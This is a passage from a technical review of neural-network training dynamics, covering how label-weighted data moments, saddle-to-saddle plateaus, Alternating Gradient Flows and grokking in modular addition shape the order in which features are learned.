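A single large step uses the first-order Taylor polynomial of gradient flow far outside its accurate range, so it misses the growth that follows. Suppose H has eigenvalues 2 and 1. One step of Damian and colleagues' procedure multiplies the two components of a neuron's weights by 2 and 1, so both remain visible. Under the linearised early flow, the same ratio of eigenvalues produced growth factors of about 400 and 20, and the gap would keep widening. One step can therefore reveal all the directions in the quadratic part at once, while gradient flow from small weights tends to find them one at a time. However, one step needs a batch of about d² examples, while many small steps need only about d log d examples to find a single direction.

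Large steps also remove most plateaus. Dandi and colleagues point out that a large-batch step moves a fixed fraction of each neuron's weight into a new direction at once, instead of gradually increasing a tiny overlap with that direction. The exception is the logarithmic wait for hard directions, which no fixed number of steps removes.

Fixing the output weights also leaves out the speed-up that their growth gave in the earlier worked example. Demir and Doğan prove that when both layers of a simplified model train together, the neurons' weights along the target direction become proportional to their output weights within a vanishing fraction of training. They observe the same rapid alignment in ordinary SGD.

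Finally, the comparison depends on whether gradient flow runs on the population loss or on a fixed data set. In population flow, no individual example's label can affect û, and no sampling noise accumulates outside the target's directions. Gradient flow on a fixed data set uses every example at every moment, so the information exponent can greatly overestimate how many examples it needs.

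## Structured inputs: how data statistics set the order

Most of the results so far assume inputs whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. The coordinates of real inputs, such as the pixels of an image, are strongly correlated, and a few directions often account for most of the variance. The label-weighted moments still drive early training on such data, but they depend on the input distribution as well as on what determines the label.

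### Correlated inputs

For a linear target y = β·x and inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ],

E[yx] = Σβ.

As in the section on linear networks, this average gives more weight to high-variance directions. If the inputs are correlated, it also includes inputs that do not affect the label but correlate with inputs that do.

For example, let x₁ have variance 4 and x₂ variance 1, with covariance 1.8 (a correlation of 0.9), and let y = x₂. Then E[yx] = (1.8, 1). The hidden weights start growing at 29° to the first axis, 61° away from the correct direction, even though x₁ has no effect on the label. A network whose weights kept this direction could still explain 88% of the variance of y. Fitting the remaining 12% is slow because the network must separate x₁ from x₂ along a direction in which the inputs have variance only 0.16. In a linear network with small balanced weights, the early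 growth rate is 2.06, while the last part of the error shrinks at a rate of about 0.27.

Correlation affects the second moment even more strongly. For Gaussian inputs,

C = E[yxxᵀ] = E[y]Σ + ΣHΣ,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. Take independent inputs with variances 4 and 1 and the target

y = 0.2(x₁² − 4) + (x₂² − 1).

The x₁ part accounts for only 39% of the target's variance, but the eigenvalues of C are 6.4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. If a neuron's output weight stays fixed, the neuron's component along x₁ therefore grows at more than three times the rate of its component along x₂.

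If the labels are not centred, the term E[y]Σ also amplifies the directions of highest variance most, whatever the label depends on.

### Inputs with one dominant direction

High variance can also help a network find a hard target. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a single-index target with direction v and Gaussian inputs that vary much more along one unit vector θ, where the variance is 1 + κ times that in the other directions. If θ = v, the input distribution reveals the target direction, so training should be easier.

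Spherical gradient flow, a common simplification of training, keeps a neuron's weight vector at length one and its output weight fixed, so only the direction can change. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron trained this way can fail even when θ = v and the data are unlimited. If the target has mean zero and information exponent s > 2, and κ is at least of order one and at most of order d^((s−2)/(s−1)), the overlap m = w·v stays near its random starting size of about 1/√d.

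The squared loss explains why. It contains half the average squared output of the neuron. For inputs with equal variance in all directions this term is constant on the sphere, but here it grows as the neuron turns towards the high-variance direction v. It therefore pushes the neuron away. Near a random start, the overlap follows roughly

dm/dt ≈ c(√κ·m)^(s−1) − m/2,

where c depends on the target and the activation. Set c = 1, s = 4 and d = 10,000, so that m starts near 0.01. With κ = 100, the pull towards v is 0.001 and the push away is 0.005, so the neuron stays nearly perpendicular to v. With κ = 400, the pull is 0.008 and the overlap grows. The push comes from the network's own output, which the linearised early flow leaves out. It is strong here because the weights start at length one, and it would be negligible at first for small weights.

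Dividing the neuron's input w·x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does in practical networks, removes this push because the average squared output is then the same for every direction. The relevant overlap becomes the cosine between Σ^½w and Σ^½v, which a dominant direction can make much larger at the start. For θ = v, κ = 100 and d = 10,000, it starts near 0.1 instead of 0.01.

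One can also precondition the gradient, which means multiplying it by Σ⁻¹. In the two-dimensional example above, this turns Σβ back into β. The table shows how many examples are enough to find v, up to constant and logarithmic factors, according to the bounds of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues with s = 4 and κ = √d.

| Overlap of θ with v (value at d = 10,000) | Starting cosine at d = 10,000 | Normalised flow | With preconditioning |
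|---|---|---|---|
| No dominant direction | 0.01 | d⁴ | d⁴ |
| 1 | 0.1 | d^3.5 | d^2.5 |
| d^(−0.3), or 0.06 | 0.06 | d^3.8 | d^2.8 |
| d^(−0.5), or 0.01 | 0.01 | d⁵ | d⁴ |

A dominant direction helps even if it overlaps v by only 0.06. One unrelated to v makes the bound worse, because the flow then moves slowly along all the other directions. Preconditioning removes this slowdown but keeps the better starting cosine.

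Starting the neuron along θ, which one can estimate from unlabelled inputs, can help even more. With preconditioning, about d^1.3 examples are then enough in the third row. These results hold only if the neuron's initial overlap has the correct sign and its activation suits the target. The ReLU version also needs many extra unlabelled inputs to estimate Σ.

### Why early training looks linear

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found experimentally that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and add complexity later, but did not explain why. For small initial weights and a smooth activation, one reason is that gradient flow pulls all neurons along the same direction, E[yx].

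Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found another reason that does not require small weights. They prove that, for certain inputs, a two-layer network's early predictions stay close to those of a linear model trained on the same data. These inputs must be high-dimensional vectors with independent coordinates, transformed by a linear map that lets no direction dominate.

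The argument uses the tangent kernel at initialisation. For such inputs |x|² is close to d, and for two different examples x·x'/d is only about 1/√d. The kernel is approximately a function of x·x'/d, so we can expand it:

K(x, x') ≈ k₀ + k₁(x·x'/d) + k₂(x·x'/d)² + …

For d = 1,000, a typical value of x·x'/d is 0.03, and its square is 0.001. With n = 20,000 examples, the linear term contributes eigenvalues of about n/d = 20 to the kernel matrix. Apart from a constant offset, the remaining terms contribute eigenvalues of order one. Gradient descent therefore fits the linear part of the labels roughly 20 times faster than the rest.

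Unlike most arguments based on the tangent kernel, this one does not need an extremely wide network, and the hidden weights can change substantially later in training. Hu and colleagues also observed early linear behaviour in deeper and convolutional networks. However, the condition on the inputs is restrictive. If a few directions account for most of the variance, as in natural images, x·x'/d is no longer small and the kernel's higher-order terms can matter from the start.

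### Means first, then covariances, then the rest

With two equally common classes and labels y = ±1, the label-weighted moments have a simple meaning. E[yx] is half the difference between the class means, and C is half the difference between the classes' second moments, the averages of xxᵀ within each class. The third label-weighted moment compares third moments, and so on. In the small-time expansion, each further moment comes with one more power of the small weights. A network with a smooth activation should therefore first separate the classes by their means, then by their covariances, and only later by finer structure such as sharp edges. (As before, a moment has no effect if the corresponding coefficient of the activation is zero.)

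Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested this order in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* by training networks on copies of CIFAR-10 that keep only some statistics of each class. They drew the images of each class from a Gaussian with the correct mean for one copy, and from a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance for another. When tested on real images, networks trained on the copies at first did as well as networks trained on real images. Those trained with the correct covariances kept up for longer than those trained with only the correct means. This held for several convolutional networks and image transformers, which are much deeper than the networks in the theory.

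Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the earlier test by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data with matching low-order statistics. Performance on the artificial data rose early in training and then fell, as the networks came to depend on structure that the artificial data lacked. They also edited images so that the low-order statistics of one class matched those of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. In text, the frequencies of single words and short sequences correspond to low-order moments, and language models learned these statistics in a similar order.

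Training on copies shows that low-order statistics are enough to reach the early accuracy, and testing on artificial data shows that a network trained on real data uses them. Neither test shows that the small-weight mechanism is responsible, because these networks started from ordinary initial weights.

### How higher moments produce localised filters

The statistics learned later can change the shape of the features as well as the accuracy. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on artificial 28 × 28-pixel images. They made each image by drawing smooth Gaussian noise and passing each pixel through a saturating function, which creates sharp edges. The two classes differed only in how far the correlations between pixels extended, about 3 pixels in one class and 6 in the other.

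The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its neurons developed localised weights, large in one small patch of the image and close to zero elsewhere, while the rest developed wave patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but all the neurons developed wave patterns.

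The waves come from the second moment, C. Both classes have mean zero, so E[yx] = 0 and C is the lowest-order moment that contains information about the label. The correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, and the images wrap around at the edges, so the eigenvectors of C are waves that cover the whole image. C cannot single out a patch because every location has the same statistics.

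Localised weights require a force nonlinear in w. For a single neuron with a cubic activation, Ingrosso and Goldt split the fourth moment of the inputs into a part determined by the covariance and a remainder, the fourth-order cumulant, which is zero for Gaussian inputs. The cumulant adds a force cubic in w. If the pixels are independent, this force on weight w_i is proportional to w_i³. When the constant of proportionality is positive, a weight of 0.2 grows four times as fast, relative to its size, as a weight of 0.1, so large weights outgrow small ones until only a few remain. With correlated pixels, neighbouring weights grow together, so the result is a patch instead of a single pixel. The random initial weights determine where the patch forms.

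Two tests support this explanation. In the single-neuron model, sharper edges made the weights more localised, but deleting the cumulant term prevented localisation at every sharpness. The width of the patch also closely followed the width of the cumulant's leading component. This component was found by tensor decomposition, which is analogous to finding a matrix's leading eigenvector.

The timing is consistent with networks learning lower-order statistics first. In a one-dimensional version with 400 pixels and eight neurons, networks trained on edged inputs and those trained on Gaussian inputs initially had the same test error on edged inputs. A theory that treats the inputs as Gaussian predicted this error correctly until about 100 training examples per pixel, or 40,000 in total, when the weights began to localise.

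With enough neurons, the patches cover the whole image and closely resemble the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. A convolutional network is built to apply one small filter at every position, whereas this network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. However, the inputs were artificial and the data were plentiful, with 100,000 examples per pixel in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments with a fixed training set. Fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not normally develop such filters without special techniques.

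### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

If the first two label-weighted moments contain most of what early training uses, we should be able to compute the features directly, without gradient descent. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* turns this idea into an algorithm, Neural LoFi, which builds a network one layer at a time. The labels are centred. Each layer starts from a representation z of the input (for the first layer, z is the input itself) and proceeds as follows.

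1. Compute û, the average of yz over the training examples, and Ĉ, the average of yzzᵀ.
2. Keep the direction of û and the k eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
3. Project z onto these directions, which leaves k + 1 numbers per example.
4. Multiply these numbers by a random matrix and apply the activation function. The result is the representation z for the next layer.

After the last layer, ridge or logistic regression fits the labels. The labels affect only the choice of directions and this final regression. The random matrix in step 4 stands in for the random initial weights, which mix the selected directions differently in each neuron.

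The algorithm is also biased toward high-variance directions. Dandi and colleagues describe a correction that replaces û with (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹û and rescales Ĉ in a similar way. Here Σ̂ is the covariance of z and λ is a small positive number. In the earlier example with y = x₂ and E[yx] = (1.8, 1), setting λ = 0.1 rotates the direction from 29° to 78°, close to the correct 90°. If λ is too small, the correction also amplifies noise in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

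A second or third layer helps when the target is a simple function of features that are themselves simple functions of the input. In one test, the inputs were Gaussian with dimension d between 80 and 140. The target was the tanh of a quadratic function of about √d hidden variables, each of which was a quadratic function of the input. A fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. Neural LoFi's error dropped at about d^2.5 examples, as predicted. For d = 100, d⁴ is 100 million and d^2.5 is 100,000.

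### When a direction rises above sampling noise

With too few examples, the leading eigenvectors of Ĉ mostly reflect noise. Dandi and colleagues derive an estimate of how many examples a direction needs. Let ρ be the absolute eigenvalue of the direction in the exact matrix C, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of z along its principal directions after removing the features already found. The estimate uses the effective dimension

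D(r) = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + r),

which roughly counts the directions with variance above r. The noise in Ĉ is at most about r√(D(r)/n), where r is the value up to the largest λ_j that maximises r√D(r). The direction emerges when ρ exceeds the noise, which requires about

n ≈ (r/ρ)² D(r)

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For 1,000 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, r = 1 and D = 500. If the variance of input j instead falls off as 1/j², r is still 1 but D is only about 1.1, so a direction with the same ρ emerges with several hundred times fewer examples.

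The same formula shows how high-variance directions can make a weaker one harder to detect. Suppose the variances are 1/j², the label depends on the tenth direction, which has variance 0.01, and ρ = 0.01. If the algorithm has already extracted the nine stronger directions, r falls to 0.01 and D is about 8, so by this crude count about 8 examples are enough. If the label does not depend on those nine directions, it provides no signal for extracting them, so their noise remains and the count rises to about 11,000.

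### Results on CIFAR-10

Dandi and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and vehicles, using fully connected and convolutional networks and between 100 and 50,000 training images. In the fully connected case, its test error was consistently lower than that of ridge regression and of networks with random hidden weights. The error was lowest when the algorithm kept an intermediate number of directions, and this number stayed the same or increased with more data, as the noise estimate predicts.

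They also compared Neural LoFi with gradient descent stopped after different numbers of steps. With few images, or early in training, Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent. This held whether gradient descent trained the layers one at a time or all together, but training them together needed less data and fewer steps to overtake Neural LoFi.

Models with similar errors can learn different features, so Dandi and colleagues also compared the directions. They took the eight leading singular directions of each weight matrix in a four-layer network trained by gradient descent, and measured how much of the corresponding features lay in the span of the features found by Neural LoFi. When they trained the layers one after another, the overlap in each layer rose while that layer was training, then levelled off. This pattern was much less clear when all the layers trained together. Neural LoFi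 kept between 20 and 80 directions per layer, so a high overlap shows that its span contains the network's leading features, but not that the network learned everything in that span.

To test the noise estimate, Dandi and colleagues compared eigenvectors computed from the full data set with those from random subsets. As the subsets grew, their eigenvectors converged to the full-data ones in roughly the predicted order and near the predicted numbers of examples. Because the subsets are drawn from the full data set, the overlap must eventually approach one, so only the number of examples needed for each eigenvector to converge is informative. They describe the predicted thresholds as qualitative and not tight.

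In the convolutional network, the first-layer directions included a colour detector and several edge detectors, similar to the filters that gradient descent usually finds. This does not conflict with Ingrosso and Goldt's finding that localised weights need higher moments, because a convolutional filter is local by design and covers only a small patch of the image.

### Where the algorithm falls behind

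Gradient descent reaches a lower error than Neural LoFi once it has enough data and training time. It keeps adjusting all the features, whereas Neural LoFi never revises the directions it chooses for each layer. The comparison slightly disadvantages Neural LoFi because Dandi and colleagues did not tune the number of directions it kept. They expect the gap anyway and do not present the algorithm as a competitive training method.

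The algorithm also uses no moments beyond the second, so for Gaussian inputs and a target with information exponent 3 or more, û and Ĉ contain no information about the relevant directions in the first layer, however many examples there are. Gradient descent can still find these directions from higher moments or by reusing data. Dandi and colleagues suggest transforming the labels or adding higher moments, but finding the leading components of a higher-order tensor can be much harder than finding the eigenvectors of a matrix.

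## From the first feature to the next

The linearised early flow fails once the network's output is no longer small, but a very similar approximation works on the next plateau. By then a few neurons have grown large and fitted part of the target. The neurons that are still tiny hardly affect the residual r, so until another neuron grows, each follows the same equations as at the start of training, with r in place of the label y. Its growth now depends on the moments E[rx], E[rxxᵀ] and so on.

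The lowest nonzero moment can change from one plateau to the next. For y = 0.5x₁ + (x₂² − 1), the residual r is x₂² − 1 once the network has learned the linear part. E[rx] is then zero, so the order κ of a tiny neuron's utility rises from 2 to 3.

The loss is flat on such a plateau because the network is close to a saddle point. If σ(0) = 0, a neuron with w = 0 and a = 0 receives no gradient, so any point where the large neurons have stopped moving and the others are at zero is a stationary point of the whole network. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is training that moves from one such point to the next. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, prove part of this behavior for homogeneous networks, including deep ones. Near a saddle point where some neurons have zero weights, small weights in those neurons stay small for a long time and converge in direction, as they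 do near the origin. In their experiments the network then moved to another such saddle point, but no general proof covers all of training.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues turn this picture into an algorithm, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), which predicts the time and size of each drop in the loss. It divides the neurons into active ones, which have grown to order one, and dormant ones, which have not. All neurons start dormant. As before, θ stands for all the weights of one neuron and θ̄ for their direction. The algorithm repeats four steps.

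1. Each dormant neuron turns uphill on its utility U(θ) = E[r aσ(w·x)], independently of the others.
2. For each dormant neuron, the algorithm adds up the accumulated utility S(t) = ∫ κU(θ̄) dt along the way.
3. The first neuron whose S reaches its threshold becomes active. The time at which this happens is the jump time. The threshold is log(1/|θ(0)|) for κ = 2 and (|θ(0)|^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2.
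4. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss, with all dormant neurons set to zero, until they settle. This gives a new residual for step 1, and the dormant neurons keep the directions and lengths they have reached.

The thresholds come from the same growth equation as the escape times derived earlier. A neuron that pointed in the best direction from the start would jump at its escape time, but most neurons point in worse directions for part of the plateau, so the algorithm has to integrate the growth equation along each neuron's path.

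AGF treats the refitting in step 4 as instantaneous. This is reasonable for small initial weights, because shrinking them lengthens the plateaus but not the drops. An active neuron can become dormant again if the refitting brings its weights close to zero.

A simple example is the diagonal linear network f(x) = Σ u_i v_i x_i, in which each neuron depends on only one input coordinate and contributes one coefficient u_i v_i. Let x₁ and x₂ have variance one and correlation 0.5, let y = 2x₁ + x₂, and let the weights start at 10⁻⁴, so the threshold is 9.2. The accumulated utility of neuron i grows at the rate |E[rx_i]|, if we ignore the short time the neuron takes to turn.

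| Event | Time | Coefficients after refitting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3.5 |
| Neuron 1 jumps | 3.7 | 2.5 and 0 | 0.375 |
| Neuron 2 jumps | 6.1 | 2 and 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 initially grows at rate 2.5 and neuron 2 at rate 2, so neuron 1 reaches the threshold first, at t = 3.7. It overshoots to 2.5 because it also fits the part of x₂ that correlates with x₁. The rate for neuron 2 then falls to 0.75, but this neuron has already accumulated 7.4 of the 9.2 needed to reach the threshold, so it jumps only 2.5 time units later. Starting again from 10⁻⁴ at the lower rate would have taken 12 time units. If the refitting had reversed the sign of E[rx₂], neuron 2 would first have shrunk back to its starting size and then grown with the opposite sign.

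### Where the algorithm matches gradient flow

Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF is correct for diagonal linear networks. Pesme and Flammarion had already worked out the sequence of saddle points and jump times that gradient flow follows in these networks as the initial weights go to zero, and AGF produces the same sequence in that limit.

In a fully connected linear network, all the neurons grow along the same leading direction at once, so no single neuron activates first. Kunin and colleagues therefore apply the algorithm to orthogonal pairs of input and output directions. Each round adds the leading singular direction of E[rxᵀ] and then refits the best linear map of the new rank. With correlated inputs, refitting changes the remaining singular values, so one has to work out the order round by round. They conjecture that gradient flow follows this sequence for vanishing initial weights,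 and their simulations with correlated Gaussian inputs agree well with the conjecture. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves that, for whitened inputs and the special starting weights it uses, the weights between two transitions approach a strict saddle, a stationary point from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

For κ > 2, even the timing of a single jump is harder to predict. As α shrinks, the share of the plateau that neurons spend turning vanishes when κ = 2 but stays fixed when κ > 2, so assuming that neurons align instantly gives only a lower bound on the jump time when κ > 2. Kunin and colleagues obtain such bounds for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each attention head multiplies three sets of weights, so κ = 3. The heads learn the principal components of the inputs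 one at a time, starting with the highest-variance component, and running AGF numerically closely reproduces the drops in the loss.

### What grows at each step

Zhang and colleagues explain why each step tends to add only one unit or a few, and what a unit is in different architectures.

| Architecture | What increases during training |
|---|---|
| Linear network | rank of the linear map |
| ReLU network | number of kinks, where the slope changes |
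| Convolutional network | number of distinct kernels |
| Self-attention | number of attention heads in use |

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In a ReLU network, two neurons whose weights are positive multiples of each other also stay that way, so 100 neurons that share one direction behave as a single neuron. In a linear network, any linear dependence between neurons persists. If early training brings the weights of a wide network close to such a set, the network behaves like a narrow one until it reaches the best fit that the narrow one can achieve. That point is usually a saddle point of the wide network. Zhang and colleagues prove that these sets and stationary points exist in deep networks too. Their argument that the weights move between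 them during training is heuristic, and they work it out in detail only for two-layer networks.

Plateaus can have two different causes. In linear networks, they come from the data. Let s₁ be the singular value of the strongest direction and s₂ that of the next. When the weights along the first direction reach order one, the weights along the second are still of order α^(1 − s₂/s₁). With an initial weight scale of α = 10⁻⁴ and singular values of 2 and 1, this is 0.01, so there is a clear second plateau. With singular values of 2 and 1.8, it is 0.4, and the two steps merge.

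In networks where each unit is quadratic in its input weights, the initialisation causes the plateaus, because the unit with the largest starting weights outgrows the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making all the relevant singular values equal. The linear network lost every plateau except the first. Linear self-attention kept its plateaus, but they became shorter.

Small initial weights are not strictly necessary for plateaus either. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, the loss fell immediately and the plateaus came later.

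Some networks do not learn in steps. A tanh network starting from small weights first develops parallel weight vectors, but tanh is not homogeneous, so parallel neurons need not stay parallel and no mechanism brings the network to the next saddle point. A linear network with one output needs only one unit, so it has no further feature to learn after the first drop in the loss. Rawal and DeWeese find a related limitation for smooth networks with one output and targets made of several features. For y = tanh(x₁) + ½tanh(x₂) with standard Gaussian inputs, E[yx] points along (2, 1). The overlaps with the two features therefore grow together in the ratio 2 to 1, and the network escapes from a saddle point once instead of once for each feature.

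### Modular addition as a test

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Trained networks solve the task with weights that form cosine waves over the numbers, called Fourier features. Trigonometric identities turn the product of a wave in a and a wave in b into a wave in a + b.

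Kunin and colleagues use AGF to predict the order in which these waves appear. They encode the number a as a fixed list of p values, the template, shifted cyclically by a places. The template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the coefficient at frequency k has size c_k. The network uses the squared activation, and each neuron has one weight vector for each input and one for the output.

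In terms of waves, the utility of a dormant neuron is a sum over frequencies. Each term is c_k³ times the product of the amplitudes of the neuron's three weight vectors at that frequency, and it is largest when the phases match. Because the amplitudes are multiplied together, a neuron has higher utility when it concentrates on one frequency. If two frequencies have equal coefficients, a neuron that divides its squared length evenly between them has only 71% of the utility of a neuron that uses one. The best direction for a dormant neuron is therefore a single wave at the frequency with the largest coefficient. Once a group of neurons has fitted this wave, which six neurons can do exactly, the loss has fallen by c_k²/p. The new utility has the same form but lacks that frequency, so the next group learns the frequency with the second-largest coefficient.

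The test of the prediction used p = 20, 18 neurons and a template with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and AGF run from the same starting weights followed gradient descent closely. The formula gives successive losses of about 6.6, 1.6, 0.3 and zero.

This is a fairly easy test, because halving a coefficient slows growth by a factor of eight. A neuron that already sits at a weaker frequency is also stable, although Kunin and colleagues state that the utility has no local maxima there. Because the total length is fixed, adding a small amplitude δ of another frequency gains utility of order δ³ but loses utility of order δ². The starting weights therefore also affect the order of learning, as Yarotsky and colleagues found for the related diagonal tensors. With coefficients of 10 and 9, a neuron whose starting weights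 happen to favor the weaker frequency could easily jump first.

Most experiments on modular addition use one-hot inputs, which are lists with a single one and zeros elsewhere. The coefficients of such a template are all equal, so their size can't be used to predict the order in which frequencies are learned. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case starting from small weights. The frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the largest initial amplitude and best-matched phases comes to dominate. In an experiment with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Modular addition can therefore fall on either side of Zhang and colleagues' distinction, depending on how the numbers are encoded.

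*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis from pairs of numbers to sequences of elements from a general group, and again finds that networks learn Fourier features greedily, in order of importance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes earlier analyses for writing the weights as waves from the outset, and instead derives the selected frequencies from statistics of the training data.

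### Memorising first and generalising later

The experiment that tested AGF used all p² pairs of numbers for training, so the network could not memorise some pairs and fail on others. When researchers hold some pairs back, networks often fit the training pairs early and succeed on the rest only much later, a delay known as grokking. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, by Yuandong Tian, explains the delay using a different initialisation, in which the output weights start small but the hidden weights have ordinary random values. The hidden layer therefore provides random features from the first step, and the output layer memorises the training data using them.

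The derivation of the small-time expansion already gave the leading term of the signal G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ that reaches the hidden layer. Here F is the matrix of hidden activations, Y the matrix of labels and V the output weights. (F and Y are centred, so that each column has mean zero.) With the error terms included, the expansion is

G(t) = t YYᵀF + O(α) + O(αt) + O(t²),

where α is the size of the initial output weights. The matrix YYᵀ compares the labels of every pair of examples. For a given example, the leading term raises a neuron's activation if the neuron already responds strongly to other examples with the same answer. It therefore pushes each neuron towards a feature that depends on the answer instead of on the particular pair of numbers.

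This useful signal is brief because it contains the residual Y − FV, which shrinks as the output layer memorises. Weight decay of strength η keeps the output weights slightly too small for a perfect fit, so a little of the signal remains. Tian shows that this remaining signal is proportional to η YYᵀF when the hidden weights are random, the network is wide, and all pairs of different inputs are nearly equally similar.

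The simplest case has one example with label 1 and a fixed hidden activation of 1. (We skip centring because it makes no sense with one example.) The signal is G = (1 − v)v, where v is the output weight. If v starts at zero, G first grows like t, peaks at 0.25 near t = 0.7, and then decays towards η. For η = 0.0002, the remaining signal is 1,250 times weaker than the peak and takes about 2,500 time units to add up to as much as the initial burst. Halving η doubles this time, and with η = 0 the signal decays to zero. If the initial burst is too short to reorganise the hidden layer, any later reorganisation depends on the remaining signal.

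Tian's experiment trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 40% of all pairs, with p = 71. The network eventually generalised with weight decay η = 0.0002, but not without weight decay. The output weights made their large change before the hidden weights did, as the theory predicts. Very small initial weights or a high initial learning rate can make weight decay unnecessary, by letting the hidden layer receive enough signal before the output layer has fitted the data.

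Once the signal arrives, each hidden neuron's weights w move uphill on their own energy function, ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|², where the rows of X are the inputs. This energy is closely related to the utility in AGF, with the output weights replaced by the values that the labels give them. With the squared activation, an odd p and all pairs of numbers in the training set, every local maximum is a single Fourier frequency. On the order of p log p randomly chosen pairs are enough to preserve these maxima, and in Tian's experiments the boundary between memorising and generalising was near this prediction. With too few pairs, the maxima can correspond to memorised examples, in which case training longer does not help.

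Later in training the two theories agree more closely. Tian proves that after the hidden layer has learned some of the frequencies, the signal changes so that only the frequencies it has not yet learned remain as local maxima. The theories differ mainly in where the delay appears, because in AGF both layers start small and the training loss stays flat, while in Tian's account the training loss falls early and the test accuracy plateaus.

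Tian's theory does not predict how long the transitions between stages take, and its analysis of the maxima requires inputs with a group structure. He et al. also divide grokking into three stages, but they find that frequencies already compete during memorisation, the first stage. Weight decay then removes the remaining noise in the other two. The early competition suggests that the hidden features are not always as random during memorisation as Tian's expansion assumes.

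### Smooth loss curves

On natural data, the loss often falls smoothly even when training starts from small weights, which seems to contradict the plateaus and drops that AGF predicts. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that AGF may apply only in some regimes. They also suggest that a smooth curve can consist of many small steps that blend together.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that this can happen. Their target is a sum of many functions of perpendicular directions, with Gaussian inputs, and the strength of the j-th function is proportional to j^(−β) for some β > ½. Each function is even and has information exponent above 2, so the network has to search for a long time before it finds any one direction. The network trains both layers together on fresh examples from very small weights. It learns each direction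 in a window much shorter than the wait before it, and the wait for the j-th direction is proportional to j^β, up to logarithmic factors. At time t, the network has therefore learned roughly the first t^(1/β) directions, in suitable units. The loss that remains is the sum of the squared strengths of the others, which falls as

t^(−(2β − 1)/β)

until the network runs out of neurons.

For β = 1, the loss falls as 1/t. The first direction accounts for about 61% of the initial loss, so its step is easy to see. The tenth step removes about 10% of the remaining loss, and the hundredth about 1%. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the later steps quickly merge into a curve that looks smooth, although the network still learns every direction abruptly. Steps merge in a similar way in linear networks with many singular values.

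The proof shows that smooth curves are compatible with stepwise learning, but it assumes that the target's directions are perpendicular and that their strengths follow a power law. Evidence from images is less direct. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on images, and divided the networks' outputs by a factor γ. Raising γ has much the same effect as shrinking the initial weights. When γ was very large, the loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes with further steps. The tangent kernel of the last layer aligned with the labels before the drop.

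So plateaus occur in realistic networks on images, but these experiments do not show that the smooth curves at ordinary γ are made of small steps. Larger initial weights are another possible reason for smoothness. Zhang and colleagues simulated linear networks and linear self-attention models, and found that raising the initialisation scale made the plateaus less distinct, but the models still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

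Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using the loss alone, so they have to track individual features. This is possible with an artificial target because the correct directions are known. For example, *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) tracks the input directions to which a network's output is most sensitive and compares them with the target's subspace while the loss is flat. For natural images there is usually no list of correct directions, and the blending explanation remains plausible but untested there.

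## What the theory says about the features inside trained networks

Interpretability researchers usually have no list of correct features to check a trained network against, so they have to find the features in its weights or activations. The early training equations help by separating what the data determine from what the random starting weights determine.

### A shared subspace, mixed differently in each neuron

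Stack the hidden weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Suppose that the second moment C = E[yxxᵀ] drives early training and that all neurons have the same output weight. The solution for one neuron then extends to the whole matrix:

W(t) ≈ W(0) exp(cCt),

where c is the output weight times the activation's second derivative at zero. The exponential stretches the input space along the eigenvectors of C, identically for every neuron. All the differences between neurons come from W(0), which is random.

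For example, if the input has 100 dimensions, C might have two equal positive eigenvalues, with eigenvectors v₁ and v₂, and 98 eigenvalues of zero. Once the weight components along v₁ and v₂ have grown to 100 times their starting size, about 99.5% of the squared length of the weights lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂. Within that plane, each neuron still points at the random angle it started with. About 22% of the neurons lie within 10° of either axis, and the rest respond to a clear mixture of the two features. Training again from different starting weights would produce the same plane but different mixtures.

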